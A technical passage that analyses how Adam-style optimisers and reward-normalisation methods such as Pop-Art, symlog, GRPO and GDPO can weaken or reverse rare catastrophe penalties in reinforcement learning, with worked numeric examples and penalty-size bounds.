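At the usual settings, with distances measured in multiples of α, Adam responds to one catastrophe as follows:

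1. The squared gradient is 10^12, so v jumps to 0.001 × 10^12 = 10^9, and √v to about 31,600.
2. The catastrophe adds 0.1 × 10^6 = 100,000 to m. The first step away from the shortcut is therefore about 3.2.
3. In later steps, the catastrophe's contribution to m shrinks by a factor of 0.9 and √v by a factor of √0.999 ≈ 0.9995. The total distance moved away from the shortcut is 3.16/(1 − 0.9/0.9995), or about 32.
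4. After k steps, v is about 10^9 × 0.999^k + 1, where the 1 comes from ordinary batches. The catastrophe's share falls to 1 when k = ln(10^9)/(−ln 0.999), or about 20,700.
5. From then on, ordinary batches move x by almost a full unit per step. The remaining 79,300 steps give about 79,000 units towards the shortcut.

The estimate in step 5 is slightly too low because it omits the smaller steps taken before the effect fades, which outweighs its counting later steps at full size. Summing 1/√v over all 100,000 steps gives about 80,700 units. With either total, Adam moves about 2,500 times as far towards the shortcut as away from it. At a learning rate of 0.001, each catastrophe reduces x by only about 0.03, and x returns to 1 after about 12,400 steps.

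If catastrophes instead occur every 1,000 steps, v peaks at about 1.6 × 10^9 and falls by only 63% before the next one. Each cycle moves x about 25 units away from the shortcut and 0.03 units towards it, so the net movement is in the correct direction.

Adam's average update changes direction when catastrophes are about 12,400 steps apart, while the true average gradient changes direction when they are about a million steps apart. Between these two frequencies, Adam trains the model to take a shortcut even though the shortcut increases the average loss.

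A larger penalty barely helps, because m and √v both grow in proportion to C, so each catastrophe still moves x about 32 units. The only benefit is that each tenfold increase in C makes v take about 4,600 more steps to fade. To reverse the outcome when there is one catastrophe every 100,000 steps, C would have to be about 10^25, and its square would overflow float32.

Many language models are trained with β₂ = 0.95, including the three named at the start of this section. With this setting, the catastrophe's contribution to v falls to 1 after about 480 steps, and Adam moves towards the shortcut if catastrophes are more than about 400 steps apart.

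### Making the average last longer

One possible remedy, based on the condition in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, is to raise β₂. With β₂ = 0.99999, v averages over about 100,000 steps, which matches the interval between catastrophes. Each cycle then moves x about 251 units away from the shortcut and 33 units towards it. But the designer has to know roughly how often catastrophes occur, and the maximum step rises from 7.27 to about 73 times the learning rate.

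AMSGrad, which Reddi and colleagues propose, avoids the need to know the frequency. It keeps the largest value that v has ever had and divides by the square root of that:

v_max,t = max(v_max,t−1, v_t)

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − αm_t/√v_max,t

The denominator can never shrink, so small gradients can't go back to producing full-sized steps. In the example with one catastrophe every 100,000 steps, √v_max stays at about 31,600. A catastrophe moves x about 32 units away from the shortcut, and the ordinary batches together move it about 3 units back. This 10 to 1 ratio matches the true gradients.

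The drawback is that learning slows after the first catastrophe. Each ordinary batch then moves the parameter x by only 1/31,600 of the learning rate, and every other parameter that had a similarly large gradient in the catastrophe slows in the same way. This recreates the problem of a dominant loss term. Parameters that the catastrophe doesn't affect keep their normal step sizes.

*On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) found that AMSGrad's original convergence proof also contained an error, because it treated settings that change during training as if they were equal. The paper gives a new proof for AMSGrad and a modified method called AdamX. Heilman and Mohanty report that later work proves that AMSGrad's average loss approaches that of the best fixed parameters when β₁ < √β₂, and that Adam still appears to be more widely used.

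### When the average shrinks too far

Keeping v large for longer protects against one failure but can make another worse. Suppose a parameter has had gradients of almost zero for a long time, so v is close to zero too. When a gradient G finally arrives, the first step is

0.1G/√(0.001G²) ≈ 3.2

and momentum carries the total to about 32 units. The factor G cancels, so a gradient of 0.001 moves the parameter as far as a gradient of a million. If a parameter matters only during catastrophes, Adam therefore moves it by the same distance for a minor accident as for a major one.

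Small gradients can also make training unstable without any unusual batch. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, studied runs in which the loss suddenly rises and then recovers. Adam changes plain gradient descent's curvature limit of 2/α because it divides each gradient by √v̂ + ε, and momentum relaxes it further. For a single parameter late in training, the condition becomes

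curvature × [(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)]/(√v̂ + ε) < 2/α

As training succeeds, gradients shrink and v̂ falls with them, so α/√v̂ times the curvature can rise above the stability limit even if the curvature never changes. With β₁ = 0.9 and a curvature of 1, the limit is reached when α/√v̂ is about 38. In tests on the loss θ²/2, spikes began at almost exactly this ratio for a range of learning rates far below plain gradient descent's limit of 2.

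Bai and colleagues divide a spike into five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. Gradients become small in some layers, and v decays.
3. The rescaled curvature exceeds 2/α, so the parameters overshoot and the gradients start to grow. Because v consists mostly of older values, it continues to fall and makes the overshooting worse.
4. The new gradients become large enough to raise v, which shortens the steps.
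5. The rescaled curvature drops below the limit, and the loss falls again.

In one run with β₂ = 0.99, training crossed the limit at step 782, but v did not start to recover until step 845. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v followed the gradients closely, and the loss only oscillated. Lowering the learning rate over time does not always prevent training from crossing the limit. For the loss θ²/2 without momentum, common schedules provably still cross it if β₂ is close enough to 1.

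Larger models need a more precise warning sign because the parameters may not be moving in the direction of greatest curvature. Bai and colleagues therefore measure the curvature along the gradient. In a small two-layer network, the largest rescaled curvature exceeded the limit at 10 steps, but only 7 spikes occurred, each when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded the limit. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, random batches made this measure noisy, but requiring three consecutive steps above the limit identified all 7 of its spikes.

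Lowering β₂ to 0.9 reduced the spikes in that transformer. A 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens also had fewer spikes with β₂ below 0.999 than at 0.999. The theory covers only a single parameter, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of the loss probably contributes to spikes in large models. Rounding can start a similar sequence by setting gradients to zero, as in softmax collapse.

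Zhang and colleagues recommend raising β₂ when Adam works poorly, especially with small batches, while Bai and colleagues recommend lowering it when the loss spikes. Both recommendations are reasonable for the problems they address, but with a rare catastrophe penalty, lowering β₂ to remove spikes also shortens the time that ordinary steps stay smaller after a catastrophe. In the one-parameter model with a catastrophe every 1,000 steps, changing β₂ from 0.999 to 0.95 reverses the direction of training.

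### Repairs for spikes, and what happens to the size of a gradient

Raising ε limits how small the denominator can become. Bai and colleagues stopped a spike in a small network by raising ε to 0.1 as the spike began. That value would hardly change the one-parameter example, where ordinary gradients are 1. An ε far above 31,600 would restore the correct direction, because Adam would then divide every gradient by nearly the same number. But Adam would lose most of its ability to adapt and behave much like gradient descent with momentum.

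Peng and colleagues propose S3, an optimiser that limits the size of each update. The update's denominator is the p-th root of an average of the gradient's absolute value raised to the power p, for a chosen p of at least 1. The numerator and denominator use the same averaging constant, which keeps every update between −α and α, where α is the learning rate. Peng and colleagues report that S3 rarely had loss spikes even at a learning rate 10 times larger, and that it matched or beat AdamW runs with twice as many steps.

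The limit also removes most of the effect of a rare gradient's size. With p = 1, an averaging constant of 0.9 and no extra acceleration term from S3, a catastrophe moves x away from the shortcut for about 110 steps. Ordinary batches then move it back at nearly full speed. A penalty 10 times larger would prolong the move away by only about 22 steps.

Muon works on whole matrices of parameters instead of on each parameter separately. It averages the gradients into a momentum matrix M and factorises it as M = UDV, where D is a diagonal matrix of singular values, the strengths of M along different directions. Muon then uses UV as the update, which sets every nonzero strength to 1. If a catastrophe contributes a strength of 100,000 in one direction and the everyday task has a strength of 1 in another, the two directions get equal updates. This keeps the penalty from overwhelming the everyday task,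 but the update no longer reflects how much more severe the catastrophe is.

With a single parameter, Muon uses only the sign of the averaged gradient. Heilman and Mohanty prove that Muon also fails on their three-step pattern. In the one-parameter model with an averaging constant of 0.9, each catastrophe again reverses the update direction for about 110 steps.

The table shows the net movement of x from one catastrophe to the next, in multiples of the learning rate and ignoring the limits on x. Positive numbers mean movement towards the shortcut. The true gradient points away from it in both columns.

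| Method | Catastrophe every 1,000 steps | Catastrophe every 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | −999,000 | −900,000 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | +540 | +99,500 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | −25 | +80,600 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.99999 | −32 | −219 |
| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.999 | −25 | −28 |
| S3, p = 1 | +780 | +99,800 |
| Muon | +780 | +99,800 |

AMSGrad and the slow version of Adam keep the correct direction without plain gradient descent's single step of a million units.

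Another approach removes the after-effects of a spike. *SPAM* (2025) combines momentum resets with clipping of unusually large gradients, and reports better results than Adam across several sizes of language model. In the one-parameter model at Adam's usual settings, the first step after a catastrophe covers only about 10% of the 32 units, and momentum supplies the rest. Resetting momentum immediately after that step would discard about 90% of an already small correction. Clipping the gradient beforehand also shrinks it, which introduces the bias described in the previous section.

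Skipping batches discards their gradients entirely. Bai and colleagues cite the developers of the large language model PaLM, who dealt with loss spikes by returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping the batches around the spike. This can rescue an expensive run, but if a catastrophe penalty caused the spike, the model learns nothing from that penalty, which is also the problem when loss scaling skips a step.

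Importance sampling works better with Adam because it makes the large gradients smaller and more frequent. Suppose half of the batches contain a catastrophe, and weights correct for the true rate of one in 100,000. The catastrophe's gradient becomes 20 and the ordinary gradient becomes −2. Their average is 9, the correct push away from the shortcut, and √v is about 14. At the usual settings, Adam then moves x away from the shortcut by about 0.63 times the learning rate per step on average, and catastrophes are frequent enough that v doesn't decay much between them.

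## Rescaling rewards and prediction targets

Clipping and adaptive optimisers change the gradient after it is computed. Reinforcement-learning programs often rescale the rewards, or the numbers a network learns to predict, before computing the gradient. Dividing everything by the same factor preserves the preference between outcomes, but the everyday task's rewards stay just as small relative to the catastrophe's penalty. Shrinking large numbers more than small ones makes training easier but can reverse the preference.

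### Why predicted returns are unstable

Many reinforcement-learning programs train a value network, which predicts the return from each state. The program doesn't know the true return until the episode ends, so it builds a target from the next reward r and the network's own prediction V for the next state. The gap between this target and the current prediction is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

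With a squared loss, the gradient is proportional to the prediction error δ, which depends on the size of the returns. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to a return of about 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Returns also grow during training. A program that scores 10 points per game at first may later score 100,000, and a learning rate that suited the early games is then far too high. Because the network's predictions are part of its own targets, an update that is too large also makes later targets less accurate.

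*Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) measured losses that differed by up to 10 orders of magnitude between Atari games. Within a single game, the loss could also rise or fall substantially during a run.

### Reward clipping

The original Atari program replaced each reward with

clipped r = max(−1, min(1, r))

It limited the temporal-difference errors to the same range. As noted earlier, the program then maximises how often it scores instead of how much.

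Clipping does the same to losses. Suppose a drone's shortcut has a 99% chance of earning 1 point and a 1% chance of causing a crash that loses 1,000 points. The average reward is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the drone should avoid the shortcut. After clipping, the crash loses only 1 point and the average is +0.98. Clipping also makes two losses of 1 look worse than a single loss of 1,000.

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, in which any policy that hits at least one pin is optimal if rewards are clipped. Schaul and colleagues name Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping can make impossible to solve.

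Clipping still does well on Atari overall, because in many of the games collecting rewards frequently is a good way to get a high score. In Schaul and colleagues' comparison of single-value agents, clipping gave a clearly higher mean score than the other scaling methods. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that in Time Pilot, an agent with unclipped rewards learned to shoot a valuable mothership quickly and move on to the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so they gave little weight to rewards more than about a dozen seconds ahead. These results don't carry over to a catastrophe penalty, which is meant to make one event count more than many ordinary ones.

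### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art as a replacement for reward clipping. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The method keeps running averages of the targets Y and their squares:

μ_new = (1 − β)μ + βY

ν_new = (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ_new² = ν_new − μ_new²

The network then learns to predict the normalised target (Y − μ_new)/σ_new. To recover a return in points, the program multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ.

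This creates a new problem, because every change in μ or σ would change the recovered prediction for every state. Pop-Art therefore corrects the last layer at the same moment. If that layer has weights w and bias b, the correction is

w_new = (σ/σ_new)w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

All predictions in points stay exactly as they were. Only then does the program take its gradient step.

Because the statistics include the new target before the step, the absolute value of a normalised target cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β). At β = 0.0001 this limit is about 100, however large the rewards are.

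Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on data with rare, large targets. A small network learned to output the values of binary numbers between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed such a low learning rate to handle the large examples that it barely improved on the small ones. Normalising without the last-layer correction allowed a learning rate 10 times higher, but each large example disrupted the predictions for small numbers. Pop-Art used the higher rate without disrupting those predictions.

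They recorded the median length of the gradient in each of 57 Atari games. The table shows the range that covers 95% of the games.

| Training method | Spread of gradient lengths between games |
|---|---|
| Unclipped rewards | More than six orders of magnitude |
| Clipped rewards | Almost four orders of magnitude |
| Unclipped rewards with Pop-Art | Less than two orders of magnitude (about 1 to 20) |

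Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score, measured relative to human play, was 0.4 percentage points, and the mean difference was 34 percentage points. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts, which gave the clipped agent no more reward than pellets did.

Pop-Art largely preserves the objective. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that, with plain gradient descent, Pop-Art is equivalent to dividing the lower layers' updates by σ² and leaving the last layer's errors unscaled. A penalty of a million therefore still counts as a million in the average that the last layer learns.

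Performance on the everyday task gets worse instead. Suppose ordinary returns have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and β and the learning rate are both 0.0001. When a return of −1,000,000 arrives, σ jumps to about 10,000 and the normalised target is about −100. The gradient step lowers the last layer's bias by 0.01. Multiplied by σ, this lowers every prediction that shares the bias by about 100 points, in a task where good and bad actions differ by about 1. It then takes about 184,000 further targets for the catastrophe's contribution to σ² to fall to 1.

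### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues leave the targets alone and divide the temporal-difference errors by a single number σ, where

σ² = variance of R + (variance of γ) × (average of G²)

Here R is the reward at one step and G is the return. The discount factor has a variance because it drops to zero at the last step of an episode. The program estimates these quantities from all the data so far, so σ changes slowly and the designer has nothing to tune.

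They compared the method with unscaled training on 57 Atari games, with one run per game. The method made no meaningful difference to the score of an agent that predicted a single return, mainly because Adam already corrected for the size of the errors. It helped greatly when one network had to predict 10 returns, one for each combination of five discount factors with clipped or unclipped rewards. Without scaling, losses typically differed by a factor of about 100 between discount factors, and by more between clipped and unclipped rewards. With 10 returns, Pop-Art did almost as well as the method by most measures, but its median score was much lower.

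One of the games, Asterix, contains something close to a catastrophe penalty. Its six-digit score counter returns to zero at a million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000 in a single step. The ideal policy stops scoring just before that point. Pop-Art's statistics quickly made large jumps in response to these events, and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Return-based scaling kept the losses and the learning stable. However, stable scores don't show that the agent had learned to stop in time.

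Dividing by σ scales every error in a task by the same factor, so it cannot narrow their relative range. If a reward of −1,000,000 occurs once in a million steps and ordinary rewards are near 1, σ is at least about 1,000. Dividing by 1,000 turns an ordinary error of 1 into 0.001 and the catastrophe's error into −1,000.

The method also has a safeguard that weakens rare penalties. The program divides by an estimate from the current batch whenever that estimate is larger than σ, because a first large reward could otherwise cause an enormous step before σ has adjusted. In a batch of 1,000 steps with one catastrophe, the batch estimate is about 31,600, so the catastrophe's error shrinks to about −32 instead of −1,000. This happens every time a catastrophe occurs, and it has the same effect as cutting the penalty from a million to about 32,000.

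Researchers still adjust the size of rewards. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) trained value networks on fixed datasets, where networks often overrate actions that the data doesn't contain. Multiplying all rewards by a larger constant reduced this error, provided the network also normalised the outputs of its hidden layers. So multiplying every reward by the same constant can affect what a network learns about unfamiliar actions, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

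### Compressing large returns

Another approach is to train the network on a compressed version of the return. Pohlen and colleagues use a square-root transform:

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

To build a target, the program converts the prediction for the next state back into points, adds the reward, and compresses the result again:

target = h(r + γh⁻¹(prediction for next state))

Their agent, which also learned from human demonstrations, beat the average human player on 40 of 42 Atari games using the same settings for every game. The later Atari agent in *Agent57* (2020) uses the same transform.

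Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, compress more strongly. Their program DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on outcomes that the model predicts. It uses the symmetric logarithm, or symlog, and its inverse, symexp:

symlog(z) = sign(z) ln(|z| + 1)

symexp(z) = sign(z)(e^|z| − 1)

Unlike an ordinary logarithm, symlog accepts negative numbers, and it hardly changes numbers close to zero. It turns −1,000,000 into −13.8.

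Both transforms keep the order of any two certain outcomes. Pohlen and colleagues prove that theirs also preserves the best policy in deterministic environments, where each action in a given state always has the same result. The proof doesn't extend to chance events, because the average of compressed returns differs from the compressed average.

Take two options:

- **Careful:** a certain return of 5.
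- **Reckless:** a return of 10 with a probability of 99.9%, and −1,000,000 otherwise.

The reckless option has an average return of about −990. But a network trained on symlog returns with a squared loss learns the average of the compressed values:

0.999 × 2.398 − 0.001 × 13.816 ≈ 2.382

Converting this back gives a predicted return of 9.8, so the program chooses the reckless option. The table shows how common the catastrophe must be before each method ranks the careful option higher.

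| What the network averages | Value of −1,000,000 | Careful option wins if catastrophes are more common than |
|---|---|---|
| Original returns | −1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Square-root transform | −10,999 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Symlog | −13.8 | 1 in 27 |

The square-root transform does better than symlog because its small linear term, 0.01z, dominates for very large returns and limits the compression to a factor of 100. With symlog, raising the penalty from a million to a billion only moves the threshold from 1 in 27 to 1 in 38.

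### Predicting over value bins

DreamerV3 avoids this reversal for rewards and returns, which can be random, by predicting a distribution. The network gives a probability to each of a fixed set of values, called bins, which are evenly spaced on the symlog scale and run from about −485 million to +485 million. The predicted return is the average of the bins' original values, weighted by their probabilities:

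prediction = Σ p_i b_i

The logarithm therefore affects only where the bins are, and the averaging happens in points.

For training, the program splits each observed return between the two nearest bins. If the bins were at the symexp of every whole number, a return of −1,000,000 would be split between the bins at −442,412 and −1,202,603, with weights of about 27% and 73% so that the weighted average is −1,000,000. The network trains on cross-entropy with these weights as the target. The gradient on each logit is the predicted probability minus the target weight, so it always lies between −1 and 1. Hafner and colleagues emphasise that this separates the size of the gradient from the size of the return.

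In the example above, a network that learns the right probabilities predicts −990 for the reckless option and 5 for the careful one. Value bins are therefore one of the few methods that limit the gradient without changing which option is preferred, at least for the value network.

The method depends on very accurate probabilities. If the probability given to the −1,202,603 bin is too high by one in 100,000, the prediction is 12 points too low, an error larger than the difference between returns of 5 and 10. Learning such a small probability requires many examples, so the sampling problem described under gradient clipping remains. The bins also don't cover penalties beyond 485 million, including infinite ones.

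Even when predictions are correct, the scaling of returns affects what the policy learns. DreamerV3 divides returns by S, a smoothed estimate of the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, or by 1 if S is smaller. If fewer than 5% of returns are catastrophic, they barely affect S, so the everyday task keeps its normal scale and the penalty enters the policy gradient at almost full size. This preserves the preference for avoiding catastrophe but allows huge policy updates. If catastrophes are more common, S can grow to about a million, and a difference of 1 in everyday returns shrinks to 0.000001. DreamerV3 also rewards varied actions with a weight of 0.0003, and this reward would then outweigh the everyday task.

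Value bins are still in use. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats DreamerV3, which uses them, as a representative method of its kind. DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, keeps the bins for rewards and returns (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). However, its policy now learns from only the sign of each advantage, which is the return minus the predicted value, so tasks with different reward scales get equal emphasis.

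It also discards the information the bins preserved. An outcome a million points worse than predicted counts the same as one that is one point worse. If a risky action turns out slightly better than predicted 999 times and catastrophic once, it gets 999 positive signs and one negative sign. Dreamer 4 reduces this problem by averaging the positive and negative cases separately and giving each average equal weight, so a catastrophe still counts heavily in a batch with few other disappointments, but has almost no influence in a batch with thousands of them.

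### Group normalisation in language models

Training a language model by reinforcement learning often dispenses with a value network. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the program samples a group of answers to the same question, scores them, and compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean)/group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

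Suppose a group has eight answers. Four are correct and get a reward of 1, three are wrong and get 0, and the eighth answer's reward varies. The table shows the advantages, calculated with the standard deviation that divides by n − 1.

| Answer | Eighth answer gets 0 | Eighth gets −10 | Eighth gets −1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (four answers) | +0.935 | +0.464 | +0.353555 |
| Wrong (three answers) | −0.935 | +0.199 | +0.353552 |
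| Eighth answer | −0.935 | −2.453 | −2.475 |

Making the penalty 100,000 times larger changes the catastrophe's advantage by less than 1%. In a group of G answers, no advantage can exceed (G − 1)/√G in size, which is 2.475 when G = 8. The larger penalty also makes the advantages of correct and wrong answers almost equal, and training now reinforces both. An infinite penalty would give NaN, as shown earlier.

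The limit can reverse the direction of training. Suppose four of the eight answers take a risky shortcut and get a reward of 1, while the four careful answers get 0. The shortcut answers' advantages add up to +3.74. If one of the four instead causes a catastrophe and gets −1,000,000, the sum is −1.41. Training therefore moves away from the shortcut only if more than about 73% of groups contain a catastrophe. Under the original rewards, a catastrophe in four groups per million would be enough. A larger penalty would not change the 73% threshold.

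Some recent systems subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples a variant called Dr. GRPO and the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developers made the change to reduce a bias related to question difficulty. In the shortcut example, omitting the division restores the correct threshold of four groups in a million. It also restores an advantage of −875,000, which is still subject to any gradient clipping and to the optimiser.

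### Normalising several rewards separately

Language-model training now often combines several rewards, such as those for correctness, format and length. Adding them before normalising loses information even when they are of similar size. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two answers are each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. GRPO assigns advantages of −0.707 and +0.707 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although the better answer meets one goal in the first case and two in the second. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that when the rewards differ in variance, the most variable one can dominate the advantage regardless of the intended weights.

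Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), the method that Liu and colleagues propose, changes the order of the steps:

1. Normalise each reward separately within the group, using its own mean and standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the weight w_k that the designer chose for that reward, and add them up.
3. Normalise the sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the steps longer.

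One experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with five runs per method. GDPO's average accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and 80.7% of its answers were in the correct format, compared with 76.3%. GRPO without the standard deviation scored 29.3% for accuracy and never learned the format. On mathematics problems with a length limit, GDPO improved both accuracy and compliance with the limit in most tests, although GRPO was slightly more accurate in a few.

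Other projects adopted GDPO within months. *C-MORAL* (2026) applies it to molecule design, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) to a search agent, and *APE* (2026) to improving prompts for image generators.

GDPO prevents a catastrophe penalty from shrinking the task signal, but it discards the penalty's size. If the group of eight gets separate task and catastrophe rewards, the gap between correct and wrong answers returns to 1.87 before the batch step, as if no catastrophe had happened. But the catastrophe's advantage is −2.475 whether the penalty is 10 or a million, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor. In a group without a catastrophe, both the deviation and the standard deviation are zero, so the program must add a small constant to the denominator to avoid NaN.

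The designer can restore the priority by adjusting the weights. In the shortcut example, if the catastrophic answer still earns its task reward, the catastrophe weight has to exceed about 2.65 divided by the fraction of groups with a catastrophe. If four groups in a million have one, the weight has to exceed about 660,000. Batch normalisation then limits the advantage, which cannot exceed about 64 in a batch of 4,096 answers, whatever the weight.

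Liu and colleagues also found that weights can fail to set a model's priorities even when rewards are of ordinary size. Their models learned to keep answers short much faster than they learned to get them right. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers were too long, and only 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. On a set of competition problems, this raised the accuracy of a GDPO-trained model from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

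The same rule could give a drone its delivery reward only if it harms nobody. The drone would then lose one delivery's reward for a crash, so a policy that crashed once in a thousand flights but delivered 1% more parcels would still earn more reward than a safer one.

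## How large a catastrophe penalty must be, and what happens when it is infinite

A crash penalty stops a drone from risking crashes only if it outweighs everything the drone could gain by taking the risk. If that gain has an upper limit, a finite penalty is enough, and in some settings it only has to be about ten times an ordinary reward. With an infinite penalty, the designer doesn't have to work out the number, but the objective is usable only if at least one course of action carries no risk of a crash.

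### Disasters that follow within a known time

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* derives a sufficient penalty C for environments without randomness. The designer specifies the unsafe states, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. In some other states, disaster is already unavoidable because the car is too close and too fast to brake in time. An action is unsafe if it leads to either kind of state. The main assumption is that disaster follows an unsafe action within H steps. For a car, H is roughly the time it takes to stop. After the disaster, the program stays in the unsafe state and loses C at every step.

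An unsafe action can earn at most the maximum reward, r_max, for H steps before the losses begin. Its return is therefore at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ)

After a safe action, the program can stay safe forever, which earns at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is better whenever this exceeds the unsafe action's best return. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

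The table applies this to rewards between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.99. Losing C at every step from the disaster onward is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), or 100C, when the disaster happens.

| Steps to disaster (H) | Sufficient C per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

The penalty must be as large as 2.3 million mostly because discounting shrinks a penalty 1,000 steps away to 1/23,000 of its size. With γ = 0.999, a single penalty of about 1,700 would be enough. But a higher γ makes ordinary returns larger and so harder to predict.

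The paper's algorithm learns a model of the environment and trains partly on 10-step sequences simulated by that model, so it can learn from predicted crashes. It recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. In tests on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling or hitting their heads, it earned similar or better returns than four existing safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations. The full guarantee doesn't apply to these experiments, because the proof requires the algorithm to use the worst of the model's predictions and the tested version averaged them, which worked better.

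### Why some tasks need a larger penalty

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result, also without randomness. If failure always happens within a fixed time once it is unavoidable, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure whenever possible and gets as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the best policy, because a policy that never fails never incurs it. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and 10 steps to failure, the paper's formula gives a single penalty of about 13, close to the 11 in the table.

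In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 point per second while falling off the near end. Crossing the shelf takes 5 seconds, and each second of delay discounts a reward to 37% of its value. To make crossing the better choice, the penalty for hitting the ground has to exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one second, and about 44,000 if it lasts ten. The researchers conclude that it is better to penalise the earlier of two linked failures. If the episode ended as soon as the robot left the shelf, a penalty of only about 1 would be needed.

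The everyday reward matters too. In another example, with a discount factor of 0.6, a satellite has to hold its distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range.

| Everyday reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 for being at rest at the right distance, 0 otherwise | Anything above 0 |
| 1 for being near the right distance, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for moving fast, and a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

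With the reward in the second row, a satellite can earn points as it speeds through the right distance before failing. If a task seems to need an enormous penalty, the designer should therefore check whether the ordinary reward encourages the catastrophe.

The theorem doesn't cover policies that are allowed a small risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10, so no penalty reliably produces a risk in between. They also leave open whether any finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy. A network uses the same parameters for safe and unsafe states, so learning about one can change its predictions for the other.

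### When actions only change the odds

In a random environment, even the best action may sometimes end badly. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible. They study tasks without discounting that finish at either a goal or an unsafe state. Their penalty is

(r_max − r_min) × D/K

or −r_min if that is larger. D is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to finish from any starting state. K measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. To find it, one takes every pair of policies, looks at the state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and records that difference. K is the smallest difference recorded.

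The reasoning is the same as in the one-parameter example. A reckless policy can earn at most about (r_max − r_min) × D more in ordinary rewards than a careful one. Its extra risk lowers its expected return by at least K times the penalty at the state where the two policies differ most. With rewards from −1 to 0, D = 1,000 and K = 0.001, the required penalty is a million. It grows without limit as K approaches zero.

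The researchers claim that this formula gives the exact minimum penalty, but in their four-state example, a smaller penalty also produced safe policies at some levels of randomness. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is large enough, though not always the smallest that works.

D and K are hard to measure, so the program uses the gap between the highest and lowest returns it has predicted so far. This leaves out K, but the researchers report that the penalty still rises as accidents lower the predictions. They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching obstacles. A collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. A standard algorithm and two constrained ones all still failed fairly often. Replacing the −1 with the learned penalty greatly reduced failures, but it also lowered returns and made the robot very cautious. The method treats all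 unsafe endings as equally bad, so it can't yet treat hitting a child as worse than breaking a vase.

### What an oversized penalty costs

In theory a penalty can't be too large, but in practice a large one can slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid with a lava square, where a quarter of moves were replaced by random ones. Small penalties left the policy unsafe, while large ones lengthened training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, setting the penalty C higher by hand substantially reduced violations but slowed the growth in rewards.

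Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can discourage exploration and make the problem ill-conditioned, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. If a penalty of 11 is enough and the designer sets it to a million, the best policy stays the same, but the gradients in training become roughly 100,000 times larger than necessary.

### Catastrophes that a network forgets

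The bounds describe the best policy for an objective, but a neural network may learn that policy and then lose it. Lipton and colleagues found that deep Q-networks could drift back to causing catastrophes once catastrophes had become rare in the training data. Their simplest example is a game in which a player walks on a hill and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The solution is to walk uphill below a certain height and downhill above it. The network quickly found a nearly optimal policy, then kept switching between that policy and always walking uphill. Its rate of catastrophes settled at a constant level despite further training.

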